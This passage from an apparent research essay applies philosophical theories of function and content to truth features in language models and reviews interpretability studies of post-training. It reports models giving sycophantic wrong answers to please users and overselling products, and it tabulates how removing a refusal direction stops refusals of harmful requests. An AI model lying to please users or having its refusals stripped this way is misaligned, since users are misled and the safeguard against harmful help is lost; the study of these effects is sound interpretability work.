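Researchers can use a probe to measure when a feature fires, and patching or steering to study how the model uses it. They can investigate what maintains the feature by repeating the training with a different reward. They can't directly measure what the feature means, and theories differ on how its meaning depends on the other three.

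Rerouting changes only how the readout uses a feature. For example, a truth feature may stay low for a false sales claim even though the model has learned to make that claim. Repurposing gives the feature a new function or new content, such as "the customer would welcome this claim". A change of use alone doesn't show which has happened, because on some theories a new use can give a feature new content even if it fires as before.

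Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, describes a similar ambiguity in biology. When an animal gains an ability, we can sometimes say either that evolution modified an existing part or that it added a second part and left the first unchanged. Schwartz thinks such cases may be rare, because we can nearly always tell whether, say, a feather or some other part of the body changed. They could be common in neural networks, where the boundary between a feature and its readout is partly the researchers' choice.

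### Original and recent functions

If a part's function is whatever explains why selection kept it, we still need to know which period of selection counts. Bones may have begun as stores of phosphate, and the organs some eels use to stun prey may have begun as a way to sense it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that flight isn't the function of a penguin's flippers, even though selection once favoured its ancestors' forelimbs for flying.

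On Peter Godfrey-Smith's "modern history" account (*Functions*, 1993), a trait's function is an effect that has recently led natural selection to maintain the trait, whatever first established it. Selection maintains a trait by removing harmful variants as they arise, so a trait can gain a new function without changing.

The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba counted a trait as an adaptation only for the purpose that selection first favoured it for. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, ask why the first of many selection pressures should be special. The small bones in a mammal's ear evolved from jaw bones, but it would be odd to deny that they are adapted for hearing. We can likewise ask why pretraining should have a special role in fixing what a feature means, though pretraining usually built the feature as well as coming first.

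The modern history account also has to say how recent is recent enough. According to Schwartz, Paul Griffiths uses a period long enough for a useless trait to degenerate noticeably, given how often mutations occur. Neural networks have a rough counterpart in weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. A weight then fades unless the training signal keeps restoring it. Suppose each step shrinks the weights by one part in a million. After 5,000 steps, a weight that no longer helped would still have 99.5% of its size, and it would take about 693,000 steps to lose half. By Griffiths's standard, the recent history of a feature after a 5,000-step run would extend well back into pretraining. (Other updates could damage an unused feature sooner, so the real period might be shorter.)

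Schwartz objects that useful traits can persist without recent selection for their usefulness, because no worse variants have arisen or because selection keeps the trait for some other reason. He proposes a "continuing usefulness" account, in which an effect is a trait's function if selection favoured the trait for that effect at some time, perhaps long ago, and the effect has recently helped animals with the trait to survive and reproduce. Feathers can have the function of flight even if selection hasn't removed any worse feathers lately. The eyes of naked mole rats have lost the function of sight because they no longer provide it.

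### Four test cases

Suppose that after pretraining, a network has a feature that fires on true statements and means "true" under all the theories. Raters approve of most true statements and a few false ones. The table shows what the feature would mean in four cases, with long training split into two versions. The informational column assumes that the mix of statements stays the same.

| Case | Informational theory | Producer-based theory (Neander) | Consumer-based theory (Millikan) |
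|---|---|---|---|
| frozen network, new output layer trained on approval | true | true | approved, unless the network must also have adapted to the new layer |
| small update that leaves the feature untouched | true | true | mostly true |
| long training for approval, same firing | true | true | approved |
| long training for approval, firing moves to approved statements | approved | approved | approved |
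| exact copy of the weights, with no history | true | nothing | nothing |

In the frozen network, a developer replaces the output layer and trains only the new layer to predict approval. The new layer gives the truth feature a positive weight because true statements usually win approval. The feature would have stayed in the network even if the new layer had ignored it, so this training does not maintain it. On the modern history account, the feature therefore gains no new function.

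However, Dretske's theory allows a state to gain a function through recruitment. If learning makes the state cause some behaviour because it indicates a condition, then indicating that condition becomes its function. Godfrey-Smith points out that such a state need not be a copy of earlier successful states to have a function. The frozen feature existed before anyone asked for ratings, but it now affects the predicted rating because it is a good guide to approval. Whether it has a new function depends on whether we are explaining why the feature exists or why it affects the predicted rating.

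On a purely consumer-based theory, the feature means "approved" for the new layer, because that condition must hold for the layer's prediction to succeed. But Millikan also requires that selection or learning has adapted the producer and the consumer of a representation to each other. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps its tail on the water and other beavers dive for cover. If a hunter learns to find beavers by following the splashes, the splash still means "danger", even though the hunter uses it as a sign of a beaver. The frozen network is like the beaver, since it has not adapted to the new layer.

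The small update could have changed the feature but didn't. This doesn't show that the reward preserved it, because a feature can also persist through inertia. In a passage that Schwartz quotes, Godfrey-Smith accepts that if traits persist in this way, his account makes many claims about their functions false. If only the update counted as recent, the feature might have no function. Griffiths's longer period avoids this result. On Schwartz's account, the feature keeps its old function as long as indicating truth still helps the model, as it does when raters prefer accurate answers. The consumer-based result is "mostly true" because pretraining still explains most of how the readout works.

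Now suppose that training for approval continues for millions of steps, and that the feature would have faded if it had not helped to predict approval. On the modern history account, its function is now to indicate approval. It also has that function on Schwartz's account, since training has maintained the feature for this effect and the effect is still useful. But the feature may also keep its old function of indicating truth. If raters check facts, the feature predicts approval by indicating truth, so indicating truth is still useful. It would lose the old function only if truth no longer helped to explain what raters approve of.

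On Neander's theory, the feature still means "true" as long as the network responds to truth and training has favoured that response. But her rule about means and ends could favour "approved" if responding to truth was useful only as a way of matching the raters' judgements. On all three kinds of theory, the feature means "approved" if training also makes it fire on false statements that raters like and stop firing on true ones they dislike.

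In practice, it would be hard to show that the feature persists only because it predicts approval. Schwartz's example is Syk, a mouse gene that researchers studied for its role in the development of immune cells called B cells. When they bred mice without the gene, most died during development or soon after birth, apparently because blood vessels also need it. Selection may therefore maintain Syk for its effect on blood vessels rather than on immunity. Similarly, the weights that compute a truth feature may also help with something else, such as grammar. Researchers could continue the approval training on two copies of the network and block the feature's effect on the predicted rating in one of them. If approval maintains the feature, it should fade faster in the blocked copy.

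### An exact copy with no history

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, producing a physical duplicate of himself. This Swampman would talk and act as Davidson did, but it would have no evolutionary history and would never have learned anything. Most theories that base content on past selection imply that its brain states have no content, which many people find hard to believe.

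Downloading a model's weights does not create a Swampman. The downloaded weights are a copy of weights that training produced, and Godfrey-Smith's definition treats copies as members of one family with a shared history. The real counterpart is a random number generator that happens to produce the same weights, as in Coelho Mollo and Millière's thought experiment. Informational theories give the accidental network's features the same content as the original's, because they fire on the same statements. (Dretske's 1981 version is an exception, since it requires a learning period.)

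Shea (2018), in *Functions for Representation*, argues that we need some history of benefit or learning to tell a system's successes from its failures. He describes two systems formed by chance. Catcher reliably catches moving objects, while Misser reliably reaches slightly to one side, so that the objects glance off its hand. If a random change makes Catcher behave like Misser, it seems natural to say that it now fails. But if success were just whatever a system reliably does, the altered Catcher would be succeeding at what Misser does. Shea accepts that a system formed by chance has no content at first, but argues that it soon acquires some by interacting with its surroundings.

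Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply Shea's reply to language models, whose training is a history of learning. But the accidental network's weights don't change with use, so it wouldn't acquire content this way until someone trained it further. If that first training rewarded approval, approval would be the only result training had ever stabilised in it. Its truth feature could then mean "approved", while an identical feature in an ordinary model might still mean "true".

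Shea also allows a system to get a function from an effect that helps the system persist. In one of his examples, a robot keeps itself running by moving to the place where it can recharge. If a company kept the accidental network running only because users liked its answers, the network might acquire the function of pleasing users without any change to its weights.

Other defenders of historical theories question the intuition about Swampman. Millikan and Neander compare it to the idea that there could be water without H₂O, which someone might naturally have accepted in 1700. Papineau replies that his theory describes what content is in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. This reply seems reasonable for language models, since nobody will ever get billions of trained weights by chance. Bence Nanay offers a theory that doesn't depend on history, on which a trait's function is to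 do whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness. But to apply this to a network, we would have to decide what counts as its fitness, and choosing accuracy or approval would largely determine whether the truth feature's function is to track truth or assertability.

### Three objectives in sequence

A typical reasoning model has been trained by pretraining, human feedback and verifiable rewards. On the modern history account, a feature's most recent function determines its content, provided that the last stage of training was long enough to count. Two models could then have identical truth features with different contents because they were trained on human feedback and verifiable rewards in opposite orders. This is odd, but no odder than what historical theories already imply about Swampman, who is physically identical to a person but has no history. If the developer mixed both kinds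 of reward in one run, neither objective would be the most recent.

Alternatively, the original function may persist. The penguin's flippers count against this as a general rule, but Schwartz's account supports a weaker version, in which a feature keeps its function from pretraining as long as performing it remains useful. This version fits a model that still needs the facts after preference training, for example to write working code. The feature could also gain new functions alongside the original one.

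A feature's content might also depend on the topic. Shea discusses an example from Christopher Peacocke, in which a creature has the same internal state whenever a predator is 30 feet away. The state makes the creature run at the best speed for escaping a predator at that distance, but also makes it throw stones 20 feet. The state means "30 feet" if we judge by the running and "20 feet" if we judge by the throwing. Shea accepts that a state can have two contents, which may conflict, when different circumstances have stabilised two ways it affects behaviour. He doubts that this happens in the simple systems he studies, but it could well happen in a model that learns mathematics from a checker and personal advice from raters. The model's truth feature might then mean "correct" in a proof and "welcome" in a conversation about someone's poem.

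If the feature means one thing for proofs and another for poems, it is unclear what it means for a sentence about both, such as "The proof is valid and the poem scans", which is true only if both parts are true. Shea also argues that a representation's content becomes more determinate when many processes use it. If the same readout relies on the feature for proofs, poems and history, the feature's content should explain why it is useful for all three.

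Whether a fixed feature would be most useful tracking truth depends on how the errors in the three training standards are related. Suppose each stage of training covers 100 statements, and its standard agrees with truth on 90 of them. If the errors are independent, any two standards agree on about 82 statements in 100, since both match truth on 81 and both are wrong on 1. A feature that always followed truth would then help in 270 of the 300 cases, while one that always followed textual endorsement would help in 264 (100 + 82 + 82). If the raters shared all the errors in the texts, however, following endorsement would help in 282 cases (100 + 100 + 82), more than following truth. If training could reshape the feature at each stage, the feature could follow each standard in turn and help in all 300.

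The remaining option is that the feature has no single content, as Bergman says of the frog's state. This position is coherent, but it implies that there is no fact about whether the feature is mistaken in cases where truth and assertability diverge. We therefore couldn't use those cases to find out whether the model represents truth.

### The argument from shallowness

People often argue that post-training is shallow, so a feature still means what it meant before. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly as follows.

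1. Later training changes the weights only slightly.
2. So the feature still fires on the same statements.
3. So the readout still uses it in the same way.
4. So it stays in the network for the same reason.
5. If firing, use and maintenance all stay the same, so does content.
6. So the feature still means what it meant after pretraining.

For an informational theory, only the claim about when the feature fires matters, and that claim doesn't follow from small changes in the weights. If a feature sums 10,000 inputs of size 1 and training raises each weight by 0.001, the total rises by 10. An informational theorist could add that the mix of statements may have changed, because people ask a chatbot about different things from those in its training texts.

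A consumer-based theorist would reject the claim about use. A readout weight that goes from 0.02 to −0.02 has hardly changed, but the feature now has the opposite effect on the answer. Even if the weight stayed the same, the readout might now succeed only when raters approve, and on a strict version of the theory this could change the feature's content. On Shea's theory, the content could also change if the model's task has changed and truth no longer explains its success.

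On the modern history account, the weak step is the one about maintenance. Selection can give a trait a new function while keeping it unchanged, so a small change in the weights doesn't show that the reward had little effect. In the long training for approval, the weights behind the feature could end up as they began because the reward restored them whenever they started to fade.

Neander's theory supports the argument best. If the feature still responds to truth, and pretraining selected it for doing so, a small change elsewhere in the network is no reason to assign it new content. But the argument shows only that the feature has kept its content from pretraining, and that content may have been textual endorsement.

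## What post-training changes inside the network

Post-training is everything developers do to a base model after pretraining. To find out whether it changes how the model uses a truth feature or what the feature tracks, researchers can move activations and directions between a base model and the models tuned from it and see what still works.

### Where the models hold facts

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 in three versions each: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning only, and the developer's finished "Instruct" model. They began with causal tracing, the kind of patching that Marks and Tegmark used. They swapped activations from a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", into a false one with a different subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and recorded

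log [P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)]

after each swap. Averaging over many pairs gives a map of the places where the model holds the information it needs. In both versions of Llama, these were mainly the city, the country and the last token.

Across seven sets of statements, the maps for base and Instruct Llama had correlations of 0.98 to 0.998, and Mistral's were just as high. Llama's correlation was highest on the set of facts taken from the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned versions also matched their base models, except for one Mistral correlation of −0.08. That model usually called false statements true on that set, so swapping in activations could reveal little.

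These correlations make the maps look slightly more alike than they are, because Du and colleagues set the lower half of each map's range to zero, which makes places with weak effects count as identical. Individual places still differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The maps show only that both versions use information from the same places, not that they encode it there in the same way, so they don't establish that either the feature or the readout is unchanged.

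Activations patched from the base model into the tuned model almost always worked, but patching in the other direction often failed. So the tuned model's later layers can still use the base model's representations, which is evidence that the readout for this task did not change. But post-training also produced representations that the base model's later layers can't use, so the features changed at least partly.

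### The truth direction carries over

Du and colleagues found each model's truth direction by difference of means. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors scaled to length 1. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The truth directions of the base, fine-tuned and Instruct versions of Llama were very similar.

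They also fitted probes on five sets of statements and tested them on a sixth. The table gives the results for Llama's Instruct model, using either its own direction or the base model's. In the steering columns, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model becomes certain of the opposite answer.

| Statements about | Accuracy, own probe | Accuracy, base probe | Steering, own direction | Steering, base direction |
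|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| animals | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| science | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's direction does about as well as the tuned model's own, and the results for Mistral are similar. The probe columns are evidence that post-training leaves the truth feature unchanged, at least for statements of this kind. How the model uses the feature also seems unchanged, judging by the steering columns, at least when the task is to answer TRUE or FALSE.

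The researchers froze the base model's probe, meaning that they applied it to the tuned model without refitting it. This matters because a refitted probe can succeed even if the feature has moved to a new direction. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) compares frozen and refitted probes on a different task, in which the model has to keep track of which job the prompt assigned to which name. Across copies of OLMo 2 7B from successive stages of training, the accuracy of frozen probes changed differently from that of refitted ones.

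One of Du and colleagues' results suggests that post-training did change something. The base model's probe classified 81.1% of the city statements correctly in the base model and 95.9% in the Instruct model. Post-training may have moved the activations for true and false statements further apart, or it may have shifted all the activations relative to the probe's boundary, since the probe's formula has no constant term to correct for a shift. Reporting AUROC would have helped to distinguish these two explanations.

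Better separation wouldn't show that the feature tracked truth more closely. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found that the AUROC of probes for honest and dishonest conditions rose by 0.16 to 0.28 in five models after training on wrong answers, from starting values of 0.73 to 0.84. The paper cautions that the probes may have detected other traces of the fine-tuning instead of a stronger representation of honesty.

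The main limit of Du and colleagues' work is that their statements, such as "The otter is a mammal", include few if any cases where truth and assertability diverge. A falsehood that agrees with the user is one such case, and Ying and colleagues did find a difference between base and chat models there. Du and colleagues also used small models, and their steering experiments asked for a one-word verdict. A model could use its truth feature normally when giving such a verdict but ignore it when selling something to a customer, as the assistant in *Machine Bullshit* may have done.

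### Refusal as a contrast

The same methods gave a different result for refusal. Du and colleagues found a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and removed it to prevent refusals or added it to cause them. The Llama Instruct model responded strongly to its own direction but hardly at all to the one from the base model.

| Direction used on the Instruct model | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
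|---|---|---|
| none | 98% | 0% |
| its own | 1% | 100% |
| from the fine-tuned version | 36% | 98% |
| from the base model | 95% | 8% |

Here both the feature and the readout seem to have changed. This makes the result for truth more convincing, because it shows the method can detect a change when there is one.

But the comparison between truth and refusal isn't entirely fair. The researchers took every Llama truth direction from the same layer and position, but took the base model's refusal direction from the fourth-last token and the Instruct model's from the last. That alone could make the refusal directions differ. In Gemma-2-9B, both refusal directions came from the last token of the same layer, and the contrast remained. The tuned model still refused 87% of harmful requests after researchers removed the base model's direction, but refused none after they removed its own. A very small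 Qwen model was a partial exception, where removing the base model's direction reduced refusals from 85% to 13%.

Du and colleagues also looked at entropy neurons, units that make a model more or less confident without changing its first choice. Eight of the ten they identified in base Llama were also among the ten in the Instruct model, so the difference in confidence between the two versions must come from elsewhere in the network.

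### Preference training and toxic text

The idea that preference training bypasses old features instead of removing them comes largely from a study of GPT-2 medium, a small and already old model. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked how DPO makes a model less toxic. Each unit in an MLP adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the unit's activation. Lee and colleagues found units whose vectors make insults and obscenities more likely. They then trained the model on 24,576 pairs of continuations, in which the preferred continuation was harmless and the rejected one was toxic.

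On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, and the toxic vectors remained. Small changes across many earlier layers had moved the residual stream away from the patterns that activate the toxic units. When the researchers multiplied the input weights of seven of these units by ten, the toxicity score rose to 0.458.

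Lee and colleagues describe this as bypassing the toxic vectors. The units no longer fire on the same prompts, so this isn't quite rerouting, but they have the same effect when they do fire. If preference training affected a truth feature in this way, a probe would find lower values on some statements, even though steering along the old direction still worked.

A later study, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), found that these units explain only a small part of the effect. The researchers repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Setting the 256 most toxic units in each original model to their average activity after DPO produced 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity that DPO achieved.

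The rest came from small shifts in units throughout the network. About half the units moved the activations away from the toxicity direction and the others moved them towards it, but the net movement was away from it. When the researchers copied the helpful shifts from four groups of units into the original models, toxicity fell further than it had with DPO in two models and nearly as far in the other two. The original models kept their own weights, so their old readout was enough to turn the new activations into less toxic text. This again supports an unchanged readout, but the changed activity was spread over far more units than the earlier study had suggested.

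### Thin wrappers over old abilities

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) studied fine-tuning on artificial tasks, where researchers know exactly which abilities a model needs. They found that fine-tuning rarely altered those abilities and usually added a small transformation on top, which they called a wrapper. A wrapper can make an ability seem lost, but further training on a task that needs the ability brings it back within a few steps.

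This is the clearest evidence for rerouting, since the old computation remains and only its use changes. Lee and colleagues point out that the wrappers were in late layers, while DPO changed GPT-2 throughout the network. They suggest that the KL term in preference training, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks, might explain the difference.

Quick revival could also test whether a model still has facts it has stopped stating. Researchers could take a model that has learned to oversell products and briefly train it on honest descriptions of one kind of product. If its claims about other kinds became accurate within a few steps, the network had probably kept the facts. They would need to compare it with a model that never had the facts, in case the new examples were enough to teach honest selling from scratch. Even a clear result wouldn't show that the feature found by a truth probe stored the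 facts.

### How many weights change

Another argument for rerouting is that reinforcement learning changes few weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that only 5% to 30% of the weights changed appreciably across ten models and seven training algorithms, including DPO and GRPO. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar range for reinforcement learning, whereas supervised fine-tuning changed about 85% to 95% of the weights.

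Features or readouts could have changed despite these figures, because the altered weights were spread over nearly all the weight matrices. If a matrix combines 4,096 inputs into each output and training changes a random 10% of its weights, each output has about 410 altered weights, so every output can change. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the updates were nearly full-rank, so together they can move activations in almost any direction.

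Training runs with different random seeds, data and even algorithms tended to change overlapping sets of weights. The shared weights may be especially important for reinforcement learning, but *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) cites a recent finding by Adewuyi and colleagues that training a random sparse set of weights may be enough for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. We therefore can't conclude from the overlap that the shared weights contain a truth feature or its readout.

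Comparing features is more informative than counting weights. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) used crosscoders, which describe two models' activations with one shared list of features, to show which features belong mainly to one model. In Qwen models, supervised fine-tuning introduced many new features and suppressed many old ones, while reinforcement learning preserved most of the base model's features. This does not show that the readout from those features also stayed the same.

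### Differences between repeated runs

Even a real difference between a base model and a tuned one may not show what the training method does, because two runs of the same method can also differ. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured how much such runs differ. They recorded which features in one layer of Qwen3-1.7B were active together with features in a later layer, and kept the 10,000 strongest links for each model. They defined the distance between two models as the share of all links in either list that appear in only one.

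| Training | Distance from the base model | Distance between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| supervised fine-tuning, 29 steps | 0.057–0.062 | 0.034–0.038 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.032–0.036 | 0.030–0.033 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.034–0.039 | 0.035–0.039 |

Only supervised fine-tuning clearly moved the model further from its base than repeated runs were from each other. Chen and colleagues warn that failing to detect a change under GRPO doesn't show that there was none. All the runs may have made the same small change, for example, and the runs were short. When they tested whether the links that fine-tuning had moved had a different function afterwards, the results were inconsistent, so they don't claim that even supervised fine-tuning changed how the model computes its answers. The experiment alone doesn't show that either the feature or the readout stayed the same.

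Many comparisons don't include repeated runs of the same training recipe. Each tuned model that Du and colleagues studied came from a single run, and a second run might have produced a truth direction that was less similar to the base model's, or just as similar.

### New steps or better timing

After reasoning training, a model checks its results and abandons failed approaches more often than its base model does. It may have learned these steps during training, or it may have already been capable of them and learned only when to use them.

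Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this by trying to build a reasoning model out of a base model. They used a reasoning model's activations to sort the sentences in its solutions into 5 to 15 kinds of step, then trained a vector for each kind that makes the base model take that step. In the hybrid, the base model writes the solution. Whenever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, the reasoning model's activations determine the kind of step, and the software adds the vector for that step to the base model's activations.

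Four of the reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from a base model. For these, the hybrids closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between base and reasoning model while steering only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. Four others had learned by imitating a stronger model's solutions, and their hybrids closed only 11% of the gap. Steering with random vectors made the base model worse, and choosing the kind of step at random closed only 20% to 28% of the gap in the two pairs tested.

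Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already has, while imitation teaches new ones. If so, reinforcement learning would leave the features largely unchanged and change how they are read out. However, the 76% is an average. For the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrids closed only about half the gap on the harder problem sets. At 32 billion parameters, the base model solved 61% of the MATH-500 problems, the hybrid 82% and the reasoning model 96%. New steps, or better versions of old ones, could explain the remaining gap. The hybrid also consults the reasoning model at every token, so some of its success may depend on more than timing. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figure for imitation could partly reflect a failure to find the right vectors.

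*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) comes closer to studying truth features. Bangera and Gupta followed OLMo 2 1B through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They planted arithmetic mistakes in solutions to school math problems, for example by adding 3 to a number, and trained probes to detect each mistake from activations at a later step that depended on it. The share of problems the model solved on its first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but the probes' AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, a range no wider than the measurement error.

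Another probe, which classified checkpoints of the model as early or late, reached an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer but was near chance during the reasoning steps. Bangera and Gupta take this to mean that training changed the model's output but not its representation of errors.

The evidence is a little weaker than that because they refitted the error probes for each copy. The constant AUROC therefore shows that the information remained available, but not that it stayed in the same direction. They suggest that a probe from one copy should work on the others, and applying one without refitting it could check this. The probe at the final answer shows that activations changed there, but not how the model used them. The result is therefore consistent with an unchanged feature, but it doesn't test the readout. It also comes from one small model whose accuracy barely improved, and the first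 copy had already been through 200 steps of this training.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares the written solutions of reasoning models and ordinary instruction-tuned models. Three behaviours were much more common in the reasoning models at every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, while differences in other behaviours shrank as models grew. This fits the view that training makes existing steps more frequent. But a model can write "let me check" more often because of a new feature or a new use of an old one, so these counts are not evidence that either the feature or its readout stayed the same.

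### What a high cosine similarity leaves open

Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude. If the truth directions of a base model and its tuned version have a similarity of 0.9, the tuned model almost certainly inherited its direction, though what the feature represents could still have changed.

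Cosine similarity compares only the average difference between true and false statements. Suppose that before preference training a feature is 1 on 100 true statements and −1 on 100 false ones, so the difference of means is 2. After training, it is also 1 on five of the false statements, all of which raters like. The average for false statements rises to −0.9, and the difference of means falls to 1.9, but its direction stays the same. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it is still exactly 1, even though the feature now has the same value on five false statements as on the true ones. If the researchers had left those five out of the test set, the length wouldn't have changed either. Du and colleagues used uncontroversial statements, which mostly exclude falsehoods of this kind.

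Two directions can also differ substantially when their cosine similarity is only slightly below 1. If two directions of length 1 have a similarity of 0.9, the second has a part of length √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44, at right angles to the first. That part could make the feature respond to something new, such as agreement with the user, but might make no visible difference on ordinary statements.

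A low similarity between truth directions also doesn't show that their content has changed. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compared probes fitted with and without an instruction to judge whether the statement was correct. For simple factual statements, the two directions were almost at right angles in the early and middle layers, even though the model's weights were the same. Comparisons between base and tuned models therefore need identical prompts, which is difficult when only the tuned model uses a chat format.

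Finally, cosine similarity doesn't measure what the readout does with the feature or why training kept it, and both can affect content on a theory like Millikan's. Steering gives some evidence about the readout, but only for the task the researchers set. A tuned model could use the same direction as the base model, with a cosine similarity of 1, both to answer TRUE or FALSE and to decide which claims a customer would welcome. The feature might then have acquired a second content.

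## Truth probes compared across base, preference-tuned and reasoning-trained models

Du and colleagues found that a base model's truth probe also works on ordinary statements in the tuned model. A better test of whether the feature has moved towards tracking approval uses answers a model gives to please a user, or falsehoods it asserts because someone told it to.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

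A probe may do better in one model than in another because of training or because of some other difference between the models. The two models should therefore belong to the same family and have the same number of parameters, and ideally the tuned model should have been trained from the base model it is compared with. Both should process the same text, and testing both with and without a chat format is useful because only the chat model was trained on that format.

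The comparison also depends on the choice of layer. In several Llama and Qwen models, Ying and colleagues found that the best layer was the same in the base and chat versions of each model, but that probe performance fell off faster in the base models in later layers. An experimenter who chose a late layer might conclude that post-training had strengthened the truth feature, even if the two versions were much alike in the middle layers.

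The labels must also mean the same thing in both tests. If "Peter Pan can fly" were labelled true for one model and false for the other, the two probes could differ even if the models' truth features were identical. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a probe's boundary shifts when the definition of "true" changes.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

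Ying and colleagues collected five kinds of statements: true by definition ("A triangle has three sides"), true of the world, logically true, true in fiction ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethically right. Each kind had false or wrong counterparts. In Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a probe fitted to any one kind worked well on the other four.

Probes for facts about the world also separated fictional statements, such as the claim that Peter Pan can fly, from their false counterparts. They did so even though the model received each statement as a reply to a request for a fact, and no real Peter Pan can fly. We would expect this from a feature for textual endorsement, since texts about Peter Pan agree that he flies. But a truth feature might also behave this way, because people call the claim true, meaning true in the story.

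For the sycophancy set, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions on scientific and technical subjects. They then asked again, adding a short biography of the user (a physics professor, for example) and the answer the user preferred. If the model switched from its original answer to the user's, the new answer counted as a lie. The honest counterpart had the same question and biography, but the user preferred the model's original answer and the model kept it. The model agrees with the user in both cases but contradicts its earlier answer only when it lies.

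The last set separates truth from what the user expects. The prompt before each statement tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expects falsehoods. False statements therefore count as honest and true ones as lies.

Probes for ordinary truths had an AUROC of about 0.55 on this set, as they did on the sycophancy set. A probe for truth alone would rank nearly every pair here the wrong way round and score close to 0, while a probe for what the user expects would score close to 1, so neither simple account fits the result here. A probe that read both signals about equally would score near 0.5.

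The probe fitted to the dishonest-person set, which scored 0.28 on ordinary statements, can't have learned only what the user expects either. If it had, it would have scored above chance, because someone who asks for a fact expects a true one. The two results suggest that the model encodes information about both truth and expectation, and that the training set determines how much of each a probe picks up.

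### Sycophantic answers before and after post-training

Ying and colleagues repeated the sycophancy test on base models, using probes for ordinary truths (apparently the four kinds other than ethical truth). In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the probes' AUROC was 0.74 in the base model and 0.62 in the chat model. In the 8-billion-parameter version, it was 0.74 in the base model and 0.59 in the chat model. It was also lower in the chat model of a 3-billion-parameter pair.

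The result is less robust in other models. In two pairs of Qwen models, the drop appeared only when the researchers fitted the probe with a much heavier penalty on large weights. A weak penalty lets logistic regression use small differences along many directions, so the choice of penalty can determine whether base and chat models seem to differ. The sycophancy labels also depend on each model's own answers, so the base and chat tests may have used different questions.

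Because the researchers refitted the probes in each model, their figures don't show whether the base model's direction survived post-training.

The table shows what different features would do on this set, assuming that the model's original answer was right. Ying and colleagues got much the same results when they kept only cases where it was right.

| What the ordinary probe reads | Right answer, preferred by the user | Wrong answer, preferred by the user | Expected AUROC |
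|---|---|---|---|
| truth, ignoring the user's opinion | high | low | near 1 |
| truth, with the user's opinion as evidence | high | higher than for other falsehoods | between 0.5 and 1 |
| the user's approval, or agreement with the user | high | high | near 0.5 |
| a signal that plays no part in these answers | middling | middling | near 0.5 |

We would expect the drop after post-training if the truth feature had started to track approval more. But the biographies describe professors and research scientists, so post-training might instead have taught the model to treat expert opinion as stronger evidence.

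A third possibility is that the truth feature still means the same thing, while a separate signal marks answers in which the model gives in to the user. A probe fitted to the sycophancy set classified it almost perfectly in the chat model, so such a signal exists. Ying and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. They say that post-training moves sycophantic lying further from other kinds of falsehood in the activation space, and that this may be why chat models are more sycophantic. However, they didn't test whether reversing the shift would make a model less sycophantic, and Llama 70B gave in to the user on only 8.5% of the questions.

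AUROC can't distinguish between these explanations because it depends only on the ranking within the set. Average scores would be more informative. If the feature has come to track approval, a wrong answer that the user prefers should score about as high as an ordinary truth. If the difference lies in a separate signal, there is no reason to expect the wrong answer to score that high. Replacing the professor with the hopeful user from Yao and colleagues' questions would then help separate the effect of approval from that of evidence.

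For now, a separate signal seems the better explanation, because the probes still worked across ordinary truths in the chat model and the results don't show the truth feature rising on false answers. We also can't attribute the drop to preference training, because the chat models had been through supervised fine-tuning too. In the models that Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested, supervised fine-tuning had already produced most of the sycophancy.

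### A direction that works everywhere

Probes for ordinary truths failed on the two special sets, but a single probe fitted to all the sets together worked well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists, but that fitting a probe to only one kind of statement doesn't find it.

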